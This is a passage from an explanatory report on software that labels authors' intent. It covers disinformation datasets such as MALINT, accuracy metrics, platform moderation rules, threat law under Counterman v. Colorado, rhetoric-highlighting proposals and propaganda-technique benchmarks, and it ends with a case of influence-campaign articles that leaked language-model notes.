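# Automated labelling of authors' intent: reliability, control, failure modes and audit

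## What it means for software to label an author's intent

Intent attribution means inferring what an author meant to bring about by a text, or why the author wrote it. Readers do this constantly and mostly without noticing. Software can now do it too, by taking in a post or an article and assigning it an intent label, a category such as "meant to inform", "meant to mislead" or "meant to sell". The task differs from authorship identification, which determines who wrote a text, and from fact-checking, which determines whether the text is true.

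Suppose three people publish the same false sentence on the same day: "They have halted the vaccine trial, and nobody will say why." The trial is running normally. One author is a parent who misread a notice about a clinic's holiday closure. Another runs a parody account that mocks people who see cover-ups everywhere, and its followers know it is a joke. The third is an operative whose employer is paid to keep people from getting vaccinated.

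The three posts are equally false, but their authors' intents differ. The parent believes the sentence and wants others to know it, the satirist wants people to laugh at it, and the operative wants people to believe it despite knowing it is false. A post's effect may not match its author's intent. The parent's friends trust the parent, so the honest mistake may put off more people than the paid campaign does. Motive is the reason behind the intent, which may be fear for a child, contempt for conspiracy theories, or wages.

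Legal writers have argued over how large that step is. Guver's *The Unity of Motive* (2024) describes the jurist John Salmond's view that a motive is simply a further intention. On this view, the operative's "immediate intent" would be to spread a false sentence, and the "ulterior intent" would be the reason for spreading it, such as reducing vaccinations or earning a pay cheque. So "why did they write this?" can have several correct answers, and a label gives only the one at the level of intent its designers chose.

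In *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) adopt a definition of intention as a mental state that is part belief, part desire and part value. The parent and the operative differ in what they believe, but the sentence they both posted doesn't show this difference. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the account's history or who pays its owner.

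Misinformation and disinformation differ in the same way. The European Commission defines misinformation as false or misleading content that people share without harmful intent, and disinformation as such content that someone spreads to deceive, or for economic or political gain, and that may cause public harm. The parent's post is therefore misinformation and the operative's is disinformation. The satirist's joke looks like misinformation by these definitions because the satirist doesn't intend to deceive, but it could arguably count as disinformation if the parody account earns advertising money.

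People can also share true information to cause harm. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* report has a separate term for this, mal-information, and the operative's post would move into that class if the trial really had stopped.

Bleyer-Simon and Reviglio's *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024; a VLOP is a "very large online platform" in EU law) lists four elements that recur in European definitions of disinformation: falsity, potential for harm, intent and possible gain. Practitioners have the most trouble with intent. TrustLab, which the European Commission engaged to help assess an industry code on disinformation, chose the term "mis/disinformation" to avoid judging intent.

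### From a post to a consequence

Before software can label anything, someone has to write a labelling scheme, which lists the intent labels, defines them and gives the rules for applying them. People then label example texts by that scheme. Developers either train a model on the examples or put the scheme into the instructions of a general-purpose language model. The model labels new texts, and the operator, the body that runs the system, acts on the labels, for example by deleting a post, showing it to fewer readers, attaching a warning or passing the author's name to an official.

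*MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026) describes MALINT, a collection of 1,600 English news articles built with professional fact-checkers. Its five labels for malicious intent are undermining public institutions, undermining international organisations and alliances, changing political views, promoting social antagonisms, and promoting anti-scientific views. An annotator (a person who labels examples) and a supervisor independently judged whether each article was credible or disinformation, without seeing how the project had rated its source. They then gave each disinformation article any number of the five labels. Before discussion, the two agreed on about 85% of the credibility verdicts and 65% of the intent verdicts. Further rounds of review brought agreement between supervisors above 95%.

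The scheme has no label for an honest error. Annotators mark each article as credible, disinformation or "hard to say". In practice, when they judged an article to be disinformation, they almost always attributed a malicious intent to its author as well. They were free to assign none of the five intents, but 36.5% of all articles count as disinformation and about 36% carry at least one intent label. The team did not look for malice in credible articles because it held that such content is free of malicious intent by nature, so the scheme cannot capture mal-information, which is true information shared to cause harm.

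The researchers also dropped the articles that the experts had labelled "hard to say" from their experiments. The models therefore had no examples from which to learn to abstain, meaning to decline to give a label when there is too little evidence.

Chains of this kind are already in use or have been proposed in four settings. Social media platforms moderate posts under rules that often mention the author's intent, and *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta told Axios in June 2026 that AI did half of its content review. Researchers build disinformation detectors, and Modzelewski and colleagues found that general-purpose language models detected disinformation better when their reasoning included an analysis of malicious intent. Reading aids have also been proposed, including a highlighter for manipulative rhetoric in *Design Sketches*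 (2025), a set of product ideas from the research organisation Forethought. Governments screen what people post, and the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" effort, described in Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025), includes AI-assisted review of student visa holders' accounts for signs of support for Hamas.

### Three kinds of right answer

Nobody can check a label without a right answer to compare it with, and researchers get right answers in three ways.

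An author-reported label comes from the person who wrote the text. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, collected such labels for sarcasm, which depends on what the author meant. They asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. Users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and reword it plainly. The researchers tried to exclude tweets written just for the survey, and a trained linguist removed those with unclear explanations. That left 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets. The method works for people with nothing to hide, such as the parent and the satirist, but the operative would lie and give the same answer as the parent.

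A reader-perceived label comes from someone other than the author, human or model, who read the text. MALINT's labels are reader-perceived, as are most labels in research on authors' inner states. Readers often have little information beyond the text. Of the 42 datasets of abusive posts that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 20 mentioned intent in the annotation process and 15 gave annotators any context beyond the text. Readers may also rely on single words. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of emotions in customer-service chats, 91% of the instances of "desire" were marked by outside annotators but not reported by the participant, possibly because of words like "want".

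Oprea and Magdy found a similar gap in an older collection of tweets. Annotators had judged 58% of the tweets with a sarcasm hashtag to be non-sarcastic, although some of those authors were probably complaining about sarcasm rather than using it.

When intent is assigned, the researcher chooses it first and then has a text written to fit it. *Seeing Through Deception* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,000 verified news items, each a picture with a caption. The language model GPT-4o played a news creator with a desired influence (on public health, say) and a plan for achieving it. It then rewrote the caption, or described a new picture for an image generator to draw. This produced 12,000 items, some misleading and some faithful to the original. Three graduate students checked a sample, and their judgments matched the assigned label for 99.2% of the altered captions and 89.2% of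 the altered images.

However, the students in that check judged effect, that is, whether the new version could mislead an average reader. In a separate check, annotators found that most items did carry out their briefs. A weakness remains, because a model writing to a brief has only the brief, whereas a real author may be frightened, half-informed and well-meaning at once. Of the three people who posted about the vaccine trial, only the operative has anything like an assigned intent, namely the client's instructions.

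### Measuring accuracy

Suppose an operator runs a detector over 1,000 posts, 100 of which were written to mislead. The base rate, which is the share of all screened texts that really have the labelled intent, is then 10%. The counts might come out like this.

| | Author meant to mislead | Author did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector labels the post "meant to mislead" | 60 | 60 | 120 |
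| Detector does not label it | 40 | 840 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. A detector that never labelled anything would also score 90%. Some real models behave this way. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that handles images and text, classified every misleading item in their test as non-misleading.

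Precision is the share of labelled texts that deserve the label, here 60 out of 120, or 0.50. The other 60 are false positives, texts labelled as having bad intent although their authors had none. The parent and the satirist could easily be among them. Recall is the share of texts deserving the label that the detector caught, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. A more cautious detector usually has higher precision but lower recall.

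F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.55. The result is close to the lower of the two numbers. A detector that labelled all 1,000 posts as deceptive would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.10 and its F1 only 0.18. F1 also treats a false accusation and a missed deception as equally bad, which is questionable when someone can lose an account or a visa because of a label.

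Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. The detector labels 12% of the posts, and 10% should have the label. If it assigned the same share of labels at random, it would correctly label 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2% of all posts and correctly leave 0.88 × 0.90 = 79.2% unlabelled, so chance agreement is 0.804. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain. With an observed agreement of 0.90, that is (0.90 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804), or 0.49. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A detector that never labels anything would score 0. The 85% and 65% agreement among MALINT's annotators are raw percentages, not corrected for chance.

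*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies a neighbouring problem, the labelling of emotion. In the study, 123 social media users labelled the emotions in 729 of their own posts, and outsiders then labelled the same posts. Annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race reached an average precision of 0.38, recall of 0.29 and F1 of 0.32. Five language models, the newest from 2024, reached 0.38, 0.50 and 0.40. The models therefore caught more of the emotions that authors reported, but the emotions they named were correct no more often. Kappa against the authors' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

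Every such figure depends on the source of the correct labels. When Oprea and Magdy asked outside readers to identify sarcastic tweets, the readers' F1 was 0.616 against labels reported by the tweets' authors. On MALINT, the best model for each intent reached an F1 between 0.50 (changing political views) and 0.74 (promoting anti-scientific views), but against the consensus of fact-checkers. Nobody asked the articles' authors what they meant, so the MALINT scores show only how well a model reproduces the judgment of trained readers.

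### Three positions and six disagreements

There are three competing positions on what to do with such systems. One is that developers should give detectors the context they need to infer a speaker's state of mind, because platform rules and legal definitions already depend on it. Wang and colleagues come close to this position in the case of online abuse. Another, in the spirit of Forethought's proposals, is that software should examine a text's claims, rhetoric and sources but not its author's motive. The third is that governments and platforms should not issue automated verdicts on motive at all. Its holders can cite Duarte, Llanso and Loup (2018), who warn in *Mixed Messages?* that automated tools cannot match at scale the nuanced analysis that people do on a small scale. They can also cite the right to freedom from punishment for one's thoughts, which Shaheed examined for the United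 Nations in *Freedom of thought*.

The most basic disagreement is whether anyone, human or machine, can infer an intent from words and context reliably enough to act on it. Bias is another, because errors that fall mainly on certain groups of authors could become a prejudice that looks like a measurement. Even an accurate detector may produce many false accusations when few of the authors it screens have the intent in question, and the three camps weigh those accusations differently against the deceptions that would otherwise go unnoticed. Control is in dispute as well, since whoever writes the labelling scheme decides what counts as malice. Opinions also differ on how much lawful speech people would withhold for fear of how others will read or punish it, which is known as the chilling effect. Authors who learn how the labels work may write around them, so the detector would still flag the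 parent but miss the operative.

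## The case for inferring intent

The argument for having software infer intent starts from platforms' existing rules. Under many of these rules, whether a post stays up depends on the author's purpose, so anyone who applies them must form some view of that purpose. Software that ignores intent is liable to treat someone who says something hateful the same as someone who quotes it to object.

### Rules that already depend on purpose

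Wang and colleagues collected platform policies as of May 2024 for *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*. Twitter (now X) defined hateful entities as those that had "systematically and intentionally" promoted hateful conduct. Instagram sometimes let people share hate speech to challenge it or raise awareness, and asked them to make that intent clear. TikTok's definition covered content that "intends to or does attack" a protected group, so an attack could break the rule with or without intent.

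Meta, which owns Instagram, still has a rule of this kind. Its *Hateful Conduct* policy, as it stood in November 2026, lets people repeat someone else's hateful words to condemn or report them, and use a slur about themselves or in an empowering way, provided that their intention is clear. The policy continues: "Where intention is unclear, we may remove content." Meta also allows satire that mocks the offending idea or the people who hold it.

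Meta used to apply the satire exception without telling users about it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, urged the company to publish the exception and to let users state in an appeal that a post was satire or that they had shared it to condemn it. The board also wanted moderators to have enough time, and access to local staff, to judge such posts in context. In its response on a *comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian genocide*, Meta reported consulting academics, comedians, journalists and others, who said that "intent is key" in satire, though hard to assess, and that the target of a joke is often a clue to the intent.

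### What software gets wrong when it ignores purpose

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who posts that a vaccine is "an experimental gene therapy" uses the phrase, and someone who replies that this claim is false mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (NLP is natural language processing), studied harmful statements paired with replies that rebut them, known as counterspeech. Counterspeech tends to repeat words from the statement it rebuts. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by the two texts averaged between three and four words.

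That borrowing misled the detectors. GPT-4, the best model in the test, classified 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Perspective, a widely used toxicity-scoring tool, flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech. A model built to detect fake news flagged 98% of the replies to misinformation, but it also flagged nearly all the real misinformation, so it hardly distinguished between the two.

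Gligorić and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each text used or mentioned the harmful words. GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies for which it had answered wrongly, compared with 4.5% of those for which it had answered correctly. Prompts that taught the distinction reduced the errors. This is good evidence for a modest version of the pro-intent position. A reader can usually tell from a reply that its author is rejecting a claim, without knowing whether that author is frightened, angry or paid.

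Reclaimed slurs are harder, because the same word can express pride within a community or contempt for it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems, four built for moderation and four general-purpose, on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. None of the systems agreed reliably with those judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

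Some of these systems failed to follow their own rules. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, has a hate category for content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang point out that this definition, read faithfully, does not cover reclaimed slurs. They also tried adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts. Only the systems that take their policy from the prompt responded, and the definitions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

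So an operator can't fix a system that ignores purpose just by adding the exception to its instructions. The size of the problem is uncertain, however, because the tested models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are old. The human annotators also assumed that the author belonged to the group, which a moderator looking at an anonymous account often can't do.

### More evidence for the detector

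Wang and colleagues trace such failures to how researchers build detectors. Their review covers 42 datasets of abusive posts and 168 papers on detection algorithms. Only three of the dataset papers gave annotators some context, mentioned intent in the guidelines and also asked who the target was. Sixteen of the 168 algorithm papers used information about the author's account, and two used the platform's rules. No paper used more than six of the ten kinds of contextual information that the reviewers looked for.

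ToxicBERT, a model that labels toxic sentences, flags a sentence in which someone threatens to kill another person over unwashed dishes, because it can't detect that the threat is a figure of speech. Most people would read the sentence as a complaint about housework, because they know how housemates talk to each other.

Wang and colleagues make four recommendations, and they attach a difficulty to each.

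- **Annotation.** Dataset builders should show annotators the conversation, the user's history and the platform's norms, and should settle a written set of questions about definitions and context before anyone labels anything. Extra context may lower agreement, because annotators interpret it differently, and it raises concerns about privacy and fatigue. On the other hand, annotators sometimes disagree precisely because they have too little context.
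- **Detection.** A model should look up relevant material as it judges a post, such as the user's past exchanges and the text of the rule, and should explain its output. The difficulty is keeping performance high, since researchers' results for standard detectors are often too optimistic, and explanations can make a model less efficient.
- **Moderation.** Platforms should combine software with reports and notes from users, and moderators should feed corrections back into the system. But users bring their own biases, and groups can coordinate false reports against someone they dislike.
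- **Design.** Platforms should add friction, meaning small obstacles such as a prompt that asks people why they are sharing something. This produces direct evidence of intent and gives people a moment to reconsider, but it cuts against business models that depend on effortless posting.

The last proposal would help the satirist who posted the false sentence about the vaccine trial, since they could declare the joke. It would do less about the operative, who could declare a false intent. More context wouldn't settle every case either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that current methods can't reliably infer intent from short text, especially without enough context, and that human readers find it hard too. To demonstrate that context helps, they gave GPT-3.5 a few example sentences with and without background. The examples show that context can change a model's answer, but not how often the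 new answer is right.

They also accept that some frameworks judge abuse by observable harm, without considering intent. They therefore argue only that, as long as platforms and lawmakers define abuse by a state of mind, detectors need evidence about that state of mind.

### Intent as protection for the speaker

The best precedent for inferring intent comes from American law on threats. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Billy Counterman, who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to C. W., a singer he had never met. She never replied, and each time she blocked him, he opened a new account. Some messages were banal and others imagined her death. C. W. stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado prosecutors won a conviction by showing that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, without having to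 show that Counterman understood this.

Seven of the nine justices held that the First Amendment requires the state to prove a culpable state of mind before it can punish someone for a threat. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, so someone can make a threat without meaning to. But to punish the speaker, the state must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would take the words as threatening violence. The Court set aside the judgment against Counterman and sent the case back.

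The requirement mainly protects people who have threatened nobody. Kagan reasoned that speakers may hold back lawful speech because they fear misjudging where the line falls, a court misjudging it, or the legal bills. A rule that punishes only the culpable gives lawful speakers more room. Kagan accepted that, as a result, some genuine threats will go unpunished because prosecutors can't prove what the speaker was thinking.

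Other areas of speech law work similarly. A public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The standard for incitement is higher because incitement is so close to political protest, and the speaker must have intended to produce disorder. The defamation rule closely matches the difference between the vaccine posts, since the operative knew the sentence was false and the parent believed it. A system that judged only falsity and harm would treat the two posts alike.

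The ruling doesn't bind platforms, because the First Amendment restrains governments. But it does show that, in a fair procedure, intent can excuse people whose words look bad. Meta's rule on quoted and reclaimed speech has the same aim, but Meta may remove a post when its moderators can't establish intent, whereas a speaker goes free when prosecutors can't establish it.

Courts also have evidence and procedures that a classifier lacks. In Counterman's case the evidence was a long series of messages, including "Good morning sweetheart", which means much more when it comes from a stranger who has been blocked again and again. C. W. could describe what the messages had done to her life. Counterman could contest the charge before a judge, a jury and appeal courts, and the state bore the burden of proof. A classifier that scores one post at a time has neither the message history nor testimony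 from either side. A platform could supply some of the missing context, since it already holds account histories and records of who has blocked whom.

Even juries can misjudge a speaker. In a separate opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that some proof of the speaker's state of mind is necessary, and warned that jurors judge angry language by norms that vary between communities. Outsiders may misread the language of religious and cultural minorities, and stereotypes can affect whether a speaker seems dangerous. One of her examples is a school student who sends another student violent song lyrics. Partly for these reasons, she wanted a standard above recklessness for most threat prosecutions.

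### MALINT in detail

MALINT, the collection of 1,600 news articles that Modzelewski and colleagues built with fact-checkers, starts from a different presumption. The team acknowledges in its guidelines that an author's intention is usually unstated and that annotators can mostly only presume it. It therefore decided to treat all false or manipulative content as disinformation, which it defines as intentional. Under these rules, an annotator who finds an article misleading has also found that its author was deliberate, whereas prosecutors must prove Counterman's state of mind. The parent's post, written up as an article, would count as disinformation. The same researchers cite earlier work which found that most people who spread fake news don't do so intentionally.

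The articles come from about 50 outlets that experts had rated as reliable, unreliable or mixed. They cover eight themes, including migration, climate, health and the war in Ukraine, and average 963 words. Students annotated the articles first, then supervisors checked their work and made the final decisions, consulting a senior fact-checker where necessary. The final agreement above 95% therefore reflects how well the team resolved its disagreements. The initial agreement of 65% on intent, compared with 85% on credibility, better indicates how hard intent was to judge.

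Modzelewski and colleagues define malicious intent as a generalisation of a disinformation narrative, meaning a pattern that recurs across several misleading articles. An article that portrays NATO as an aggressor fits "undermining international organisations and alliances" whoever wrote it and for whatever reason. The five categories are therefore largely a list of storylines, described from the standpoint of Western democracies. Because storylines are in the text, they are a more feasible target for software than an individual author's state of mind.

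The team tested 12 models. Seven were small language models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, which the team fine-tuned (trained further) on 770 labelled articles from the collection. The other five were large models that worked from a prompt alone: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. In one task, the models had to classify whether an article showed one particular intent. The table gives the best F1 in each group on 500 test articles, and the score of a simple statistical model that only counts words.

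| Malicious intent | Share of all articles | Best small model | Best large model | Word counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undermining public institutions | 20.1% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Undermining international organisations and alliances | 14.6% | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Promoting social antagonisms | 13.9% | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Changing political views | 12.3% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
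| Promoting anti-scientific views | 9.6% | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The models did best on anti-scientific views, where vocabulary is a strong clue, and worst on attempts to change political views, which often resemble ordinary partisan writing. Word counts alone achieved much of the models' performance. Random guessing scored between 0.12 and 0.28.

The other task was multi-label classification, in which a model had to assign all the applicable intents at once. The researchers scored it by weighted F1, an average that gives more weight to the more common intents. Five of the seven small models beat every large one. RoBERTa Base reached 0.82, while Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the large models, reached 0.57.

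The small models had been trained on 770 similar articles with the annotators' labels. From these they could learn how often annotators gave each label, which labels tended to occur together and how strong a hint was enough. In MALINT, 24% of the articles carry at least two intents, while 12% carry exactly one. Attacks on public institutions and attacks on international bodies occur together in 127 articles. The large models received only the names of the five categories, without definitions or examples, and an instruction to answer "No" whenever they weren't fully sure. That instruction probably made them miss labels that the annotators had applied freely. The word-count model, which had also learned from labelled articles, beat most of the large models too. This suggests that exposure to the annotators' habits mattered more than skill at reading.

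The small models managed this from at most about the first quarter of an average article, because their input stopped after 256 tokens (words or parts of words). A model that can name an author's goal from the opening paragraphs is probably recognising a topic and a familiar style, and it might do badly on a new outlet or storyline.

RoBERTa Base averages only about 0.59 on the single-intent task when its five scores are weighted by how common each intent is in the collection, yet it reaches 0.82 on the multi-label task. Modzelewski and colleagues say the fine-tuned models capture how intents occur together. That could explain some of the gap, but the gap is large, so the single-intent scores are the safer guide.

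The large models are also out of date. The researchers ran them in July 2025 and chose them partly because they were cheap. Current models could therefore score higher, particularly with full definitions and some worked examples.

### Does reasoning about intent improve detection?

The most practical argument for inferring intent is that a model may catch more disinformation if it first considers what the author is trying to do. Modzelewski and colleagues call their method intent-based inoculation, after a theory in psychology that people resist persuasion better if they see a weakened version of the persuasive message and receive a warning beforehand. The model first receives the text with full definitions of the five intents, answers yes or no for each and explains its answers. It then receives the text again, together with its analysis and a warning that the text may hide malicious intent,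 and decides whether the text is disinformation.

The researchers compared this with three ordinary prompting methods, using the same five large models and five English datasets. Average F1 rose from 0.716 to 0.778, a reported relative gain of 9%, or about six points on a hundred-point scale. The gain was larger for articles (0.731 to 0.805) than for social media posts (0.686 to 0.720), and several combinations of model and prompt did slightly worse on posts. It also held for texts published after the models' training data ended, so the models weren't merely recalling stories. In a test on pro-Kremlin disinformation in six languages, the average gain was 20%.

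Inferring intent is useful even if nobody publishes a verdict on the author, because the analysis can stay inside the system as a step towards judging the text. This internal use is easier to defend than a public label, although a reader accused of spreading disinformation may not care which step led to the accusation.

It is less clear that the benefit comes from identifying intent correctly. The researchers split the MALINT results according to whether the model's intent verdict matched the fact-checkers' label. Across five models and five intents, detection was better after a correct intent verdict in 14 of the 25 comparisons, better after a wrong one in 10, and equal in one. The comparison is rough because the correct and incorrect groups contain different articles, and a group with more disinformation tends to produce a higher F1.

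The extra step may help partly because it makes the model examine the text for longer. The gain was smallest, with average F1 rising from about 0.74 to 0.79, against the most elaborate of the three ordinary prompts, which already asked for several kinds of reasoning. A useful control would have the model write an equally long analysis of something else, such as the article's sources or rhetoric, before giving its verdict.

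## The case for judging the text and its origin instead of the motive

A detector wouldn't need to analyse intent if analysing an article's sources and rhetoric helped it as much. Some designers would leave intent out even if it did help, because they want software to flag only what a reader can check: a claim without a source, a quotation that the original doesn't support, a loaded phrase, or a speaker whose past statements often turned out to be wrong. An author can respond to such flags by adding the source or correcting the quotation, but can't answer an accusation of malice with a similar correction.

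A drawback of this approach is that such a tool would attach the same flag to all three vaccine posts. The parent would learn of a mistake without being accused of lying, but the operative would get the same mild correction, and the satirist would be corrected for a joke.

### The intentional fallacy

Literary critics argued over a similar restraint in the 1940s. In *The Intentional Fallacy*, Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) held that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work. They reasoned that a successful poem is enough to show what the poet tried to do, but a failed poem is poor evidence of the intention, so the critic has to look for it in letters and diaries.

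Opponents reply that words alone don't settle what a text means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* gives E. D. Hirsch's example of Daniel Defoe's pamphlet *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*. Many readers took it for a sincere attack on the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, and only Defoe's intention seems to make it ironic. Beardsley answered that irony has to give readers some chance of noticing it. Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels went further than Hirsch and argued that a text's meaning simply is what its author meant. In their thought experiment, which *What if?* summarises, retreating waves leave a Wordsworth poem on the sand. Either some agent meant those words, perhaps the sea or the poet's ghost, or they are random marks that happen to look like words and mean nothing.

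Wimsatt and Beardsley wrote about poems and made an exception for "practical messages", which succeed only if the reader correctly infers the intention. A post about a vaccine trial is a practical message, so their essay supports today's toolmakers less than its famous phrase suggests. However, the intention in Hirsch's example is what Defoe meant to say, and a tool can try to infer that without inferring his motive, much as it would tell use from mention. A tool that did not infer even what an author meant would flag parodies as false claims.

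### Forethought's design sketches

Forethought published its proposals in December 2025. The one closest to intent labelling is rhetoric highlighting, software that would run wherever people read and underline passages that are persuasive but misleading. It would work in five steps, illustrated here with the sentence "They have halted the vaccine trial, and nobody will say why."

1. The system breaks the text into explicit and implied claims. Here the explicit claims are that someone has halted the trial and that nobody will explain it. The implied claim is that somebody has something to hide.
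2. It retrieves the relevant passages of any cited work, along with other background. The post cites nothing, so the system might look up the trial's public record.
3. It runs classifiers, each trained to recognise a type of rhetorical problem. One might mark the first half of the sentence as unsupported and another might mark "nobody will say why" as insinuation.
4. It estimates the impact and severity of each problem. A false report of a halted trial matters more than a vague "they".
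5. It chooses which flags to show, according to how severe and clear they are and whether they repeat an earlier one.

Readers would see subtle underlining for minor problems and a different colour for each type of manipulation, with a one-line explanation and links to the sources. They could hide any category. Authors could run the same tool on a draft, which might help the parent more than any label applied afterwards.

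Forethought estimates that an hour of reading would use three million tokens, assuming that a reader gets through 600 sentences (a page of 20 every two minutes) and that the system makes five 1,000-token calls to a language model per sentence. At the prices of the time, that came to at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Forethought thinks five calls is probably excessive, but it still considers an always-on version too expensive for most people. The cost per reader falls when many readers share one analysis. Forethought estimates a cost of one to ten cents for an AI-written context note on a tweet, like the notes that X displays once readers across the political spectrum find them helpful.

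Another proposal, reliability tracking, is to judge the speaker's record. The system would collect a public figure's past statements, sample them, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against events, and the promises against what the person did. Someone might be reliable on one topic and overpromise on another. Assessing a single record might involve hundreds to tens of thousands of claims and cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

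A related proposal, provenance tracing, would follow a claim back through its citations to the original data and detect sources that only cite one another. Forethought warns that errors could accumulate when a model's output becomes the input for its next step.

Forethought also lists problems with its own proposal to score people. A score could reward dull statements, since someone who never says anything bold is rarely wrong, and it could encourage people to delete claims that later look wrong. Forethought suggests keeping separate counts of who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. Vague statements are common, and its best guess is to average over their plausible readings. In controversial fields, users might choose which sources to trust, though two users could then see different scores for the same politician.

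Trust is harder to engineer. Unreliable speakers would have reason to discredit the tool or even to launch rivals, so Forethought thinks that outsiders must be able to audit the method and perhaps the individual assessments. It also asks how the operator can avoid lawsuits, and suggests a transparent method and a clear statement that the operator is only reporting what the method produced. That defence seems thin to me for a rating

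 that comes with what Forethought calls a health warning, because the operator also chose the method.

### Marking propaganda techniques

Researchers have been building a narrower version of rhetoric highlighting since 2019, when Da San Martino and colleagues defined 18 propaganda techniques, such as name-calling, flag-waving and whataboutism, and had annotators mark the exact words in news articles that express each one. A detector has to return both the words and the technique. If annotators mark "nobody will say why" as casting doubt, a detector that returns "will say why" with the same technique gets partial credit. A detector that finds the right words but names the wrong technique gets none.

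*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) assembles about 48,000 Arabic and English passages from news and social media, covering 23 propaganda techniques. On the simplest task, deciding whether a passage contains any propaganda, GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.657 in English and 0.646 in Arabic, averaged over the "yes" and "no" classes. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.673 in English and 0.505 in Arabic, where a coin toss would have scored 0.470 and 0.499. The team's small fine-tuned model did better, at 0.735 and 0.763. When the task was to mark the words and name the technique, the team's best F1 was 0.255 in English and 0.421 in Arabic.

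The labels are part of the difficulty. At least two people annotated each English article, and an expert resolved their disagreements. Agreement between the individual annotators and the final version was only 0.535 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The yes-or-no label is also strict. A passage counts as propagandistic if it contains even one technique, so one loaded phrase from a frightened parent would be enough. Under this rule, 28% of the English passages and 64% of the Arabic ones count as propaganda.

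Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, studied 1,266 news articles about two Indian controversies, a citizenship law and the farmers' protests. They argue that flagging text as propaganda isn't enough, because readers may see propaganda they agree with as neutral or factual. Their system therefore writes an explanation first and uses it to choose the words to mark. Its best average F1 was 0.364, or 0.277 on the scoring method that earlier competitions used. It flagged "unlawful" and "not legally correct" in a passage where annotators had found no propaganda, apparently because of the legal vocabulary. It also missed a jibe that a government promise was "just a lollipop and a show-off".

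Larger models don't remove the problem. *BAIT* (2026) tested six frontier language models on 50 English news articles in which annotators had marked nine types of triggers for readers' mental shortcuts. With ten worked examples in the prompt, the models identified the types of trigger in an article with an F1 between 0.64 and 0.69, close to the 0.75 that two annotators reached with each other. But no model found an article's complete set of triggers in more than 13% of cases, compared with 36% for the annotators, and the models could not reliably locate the passages that contained the triggers.

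This is awkward for a position that relies on pointing to evidence in the text. The models are best at judging whether an article is manipulative overall, which readers can't check, and worst at locating the evidence. But these results don't carry over to every flag. Neither benchmark measured whether a model can tell that a cited study doesn't support a claim, which a reader can check by comparing two passages.

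### Traces of how a text was produced

A text's origin can reveal more about its purpose than its wording does. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that impersonated news outlets. The sites belonged to a pro-Russian influence campaign exposed in 2025 by security researchers at Insikt Group and by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference. Icard and colleagues compared these articles with 2,385 by human journalists from the French press group SIPA Ouest-France.

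The operators had used language models to rewrite existing news, and they sometimes published the models' working notes by accident. A language model used to search for such leaks found them in 238 articles, about 9% of the collection, on 50 of the 84 sites. Of these articles, 115 contained comments on the model's task, 81 stated a persona, typically an expert with over 30 years of experience, and 42 had stray English in the French text. The English is the weakest evidence, since one example, an invitation to subscribe by email, could have come from a website's template.

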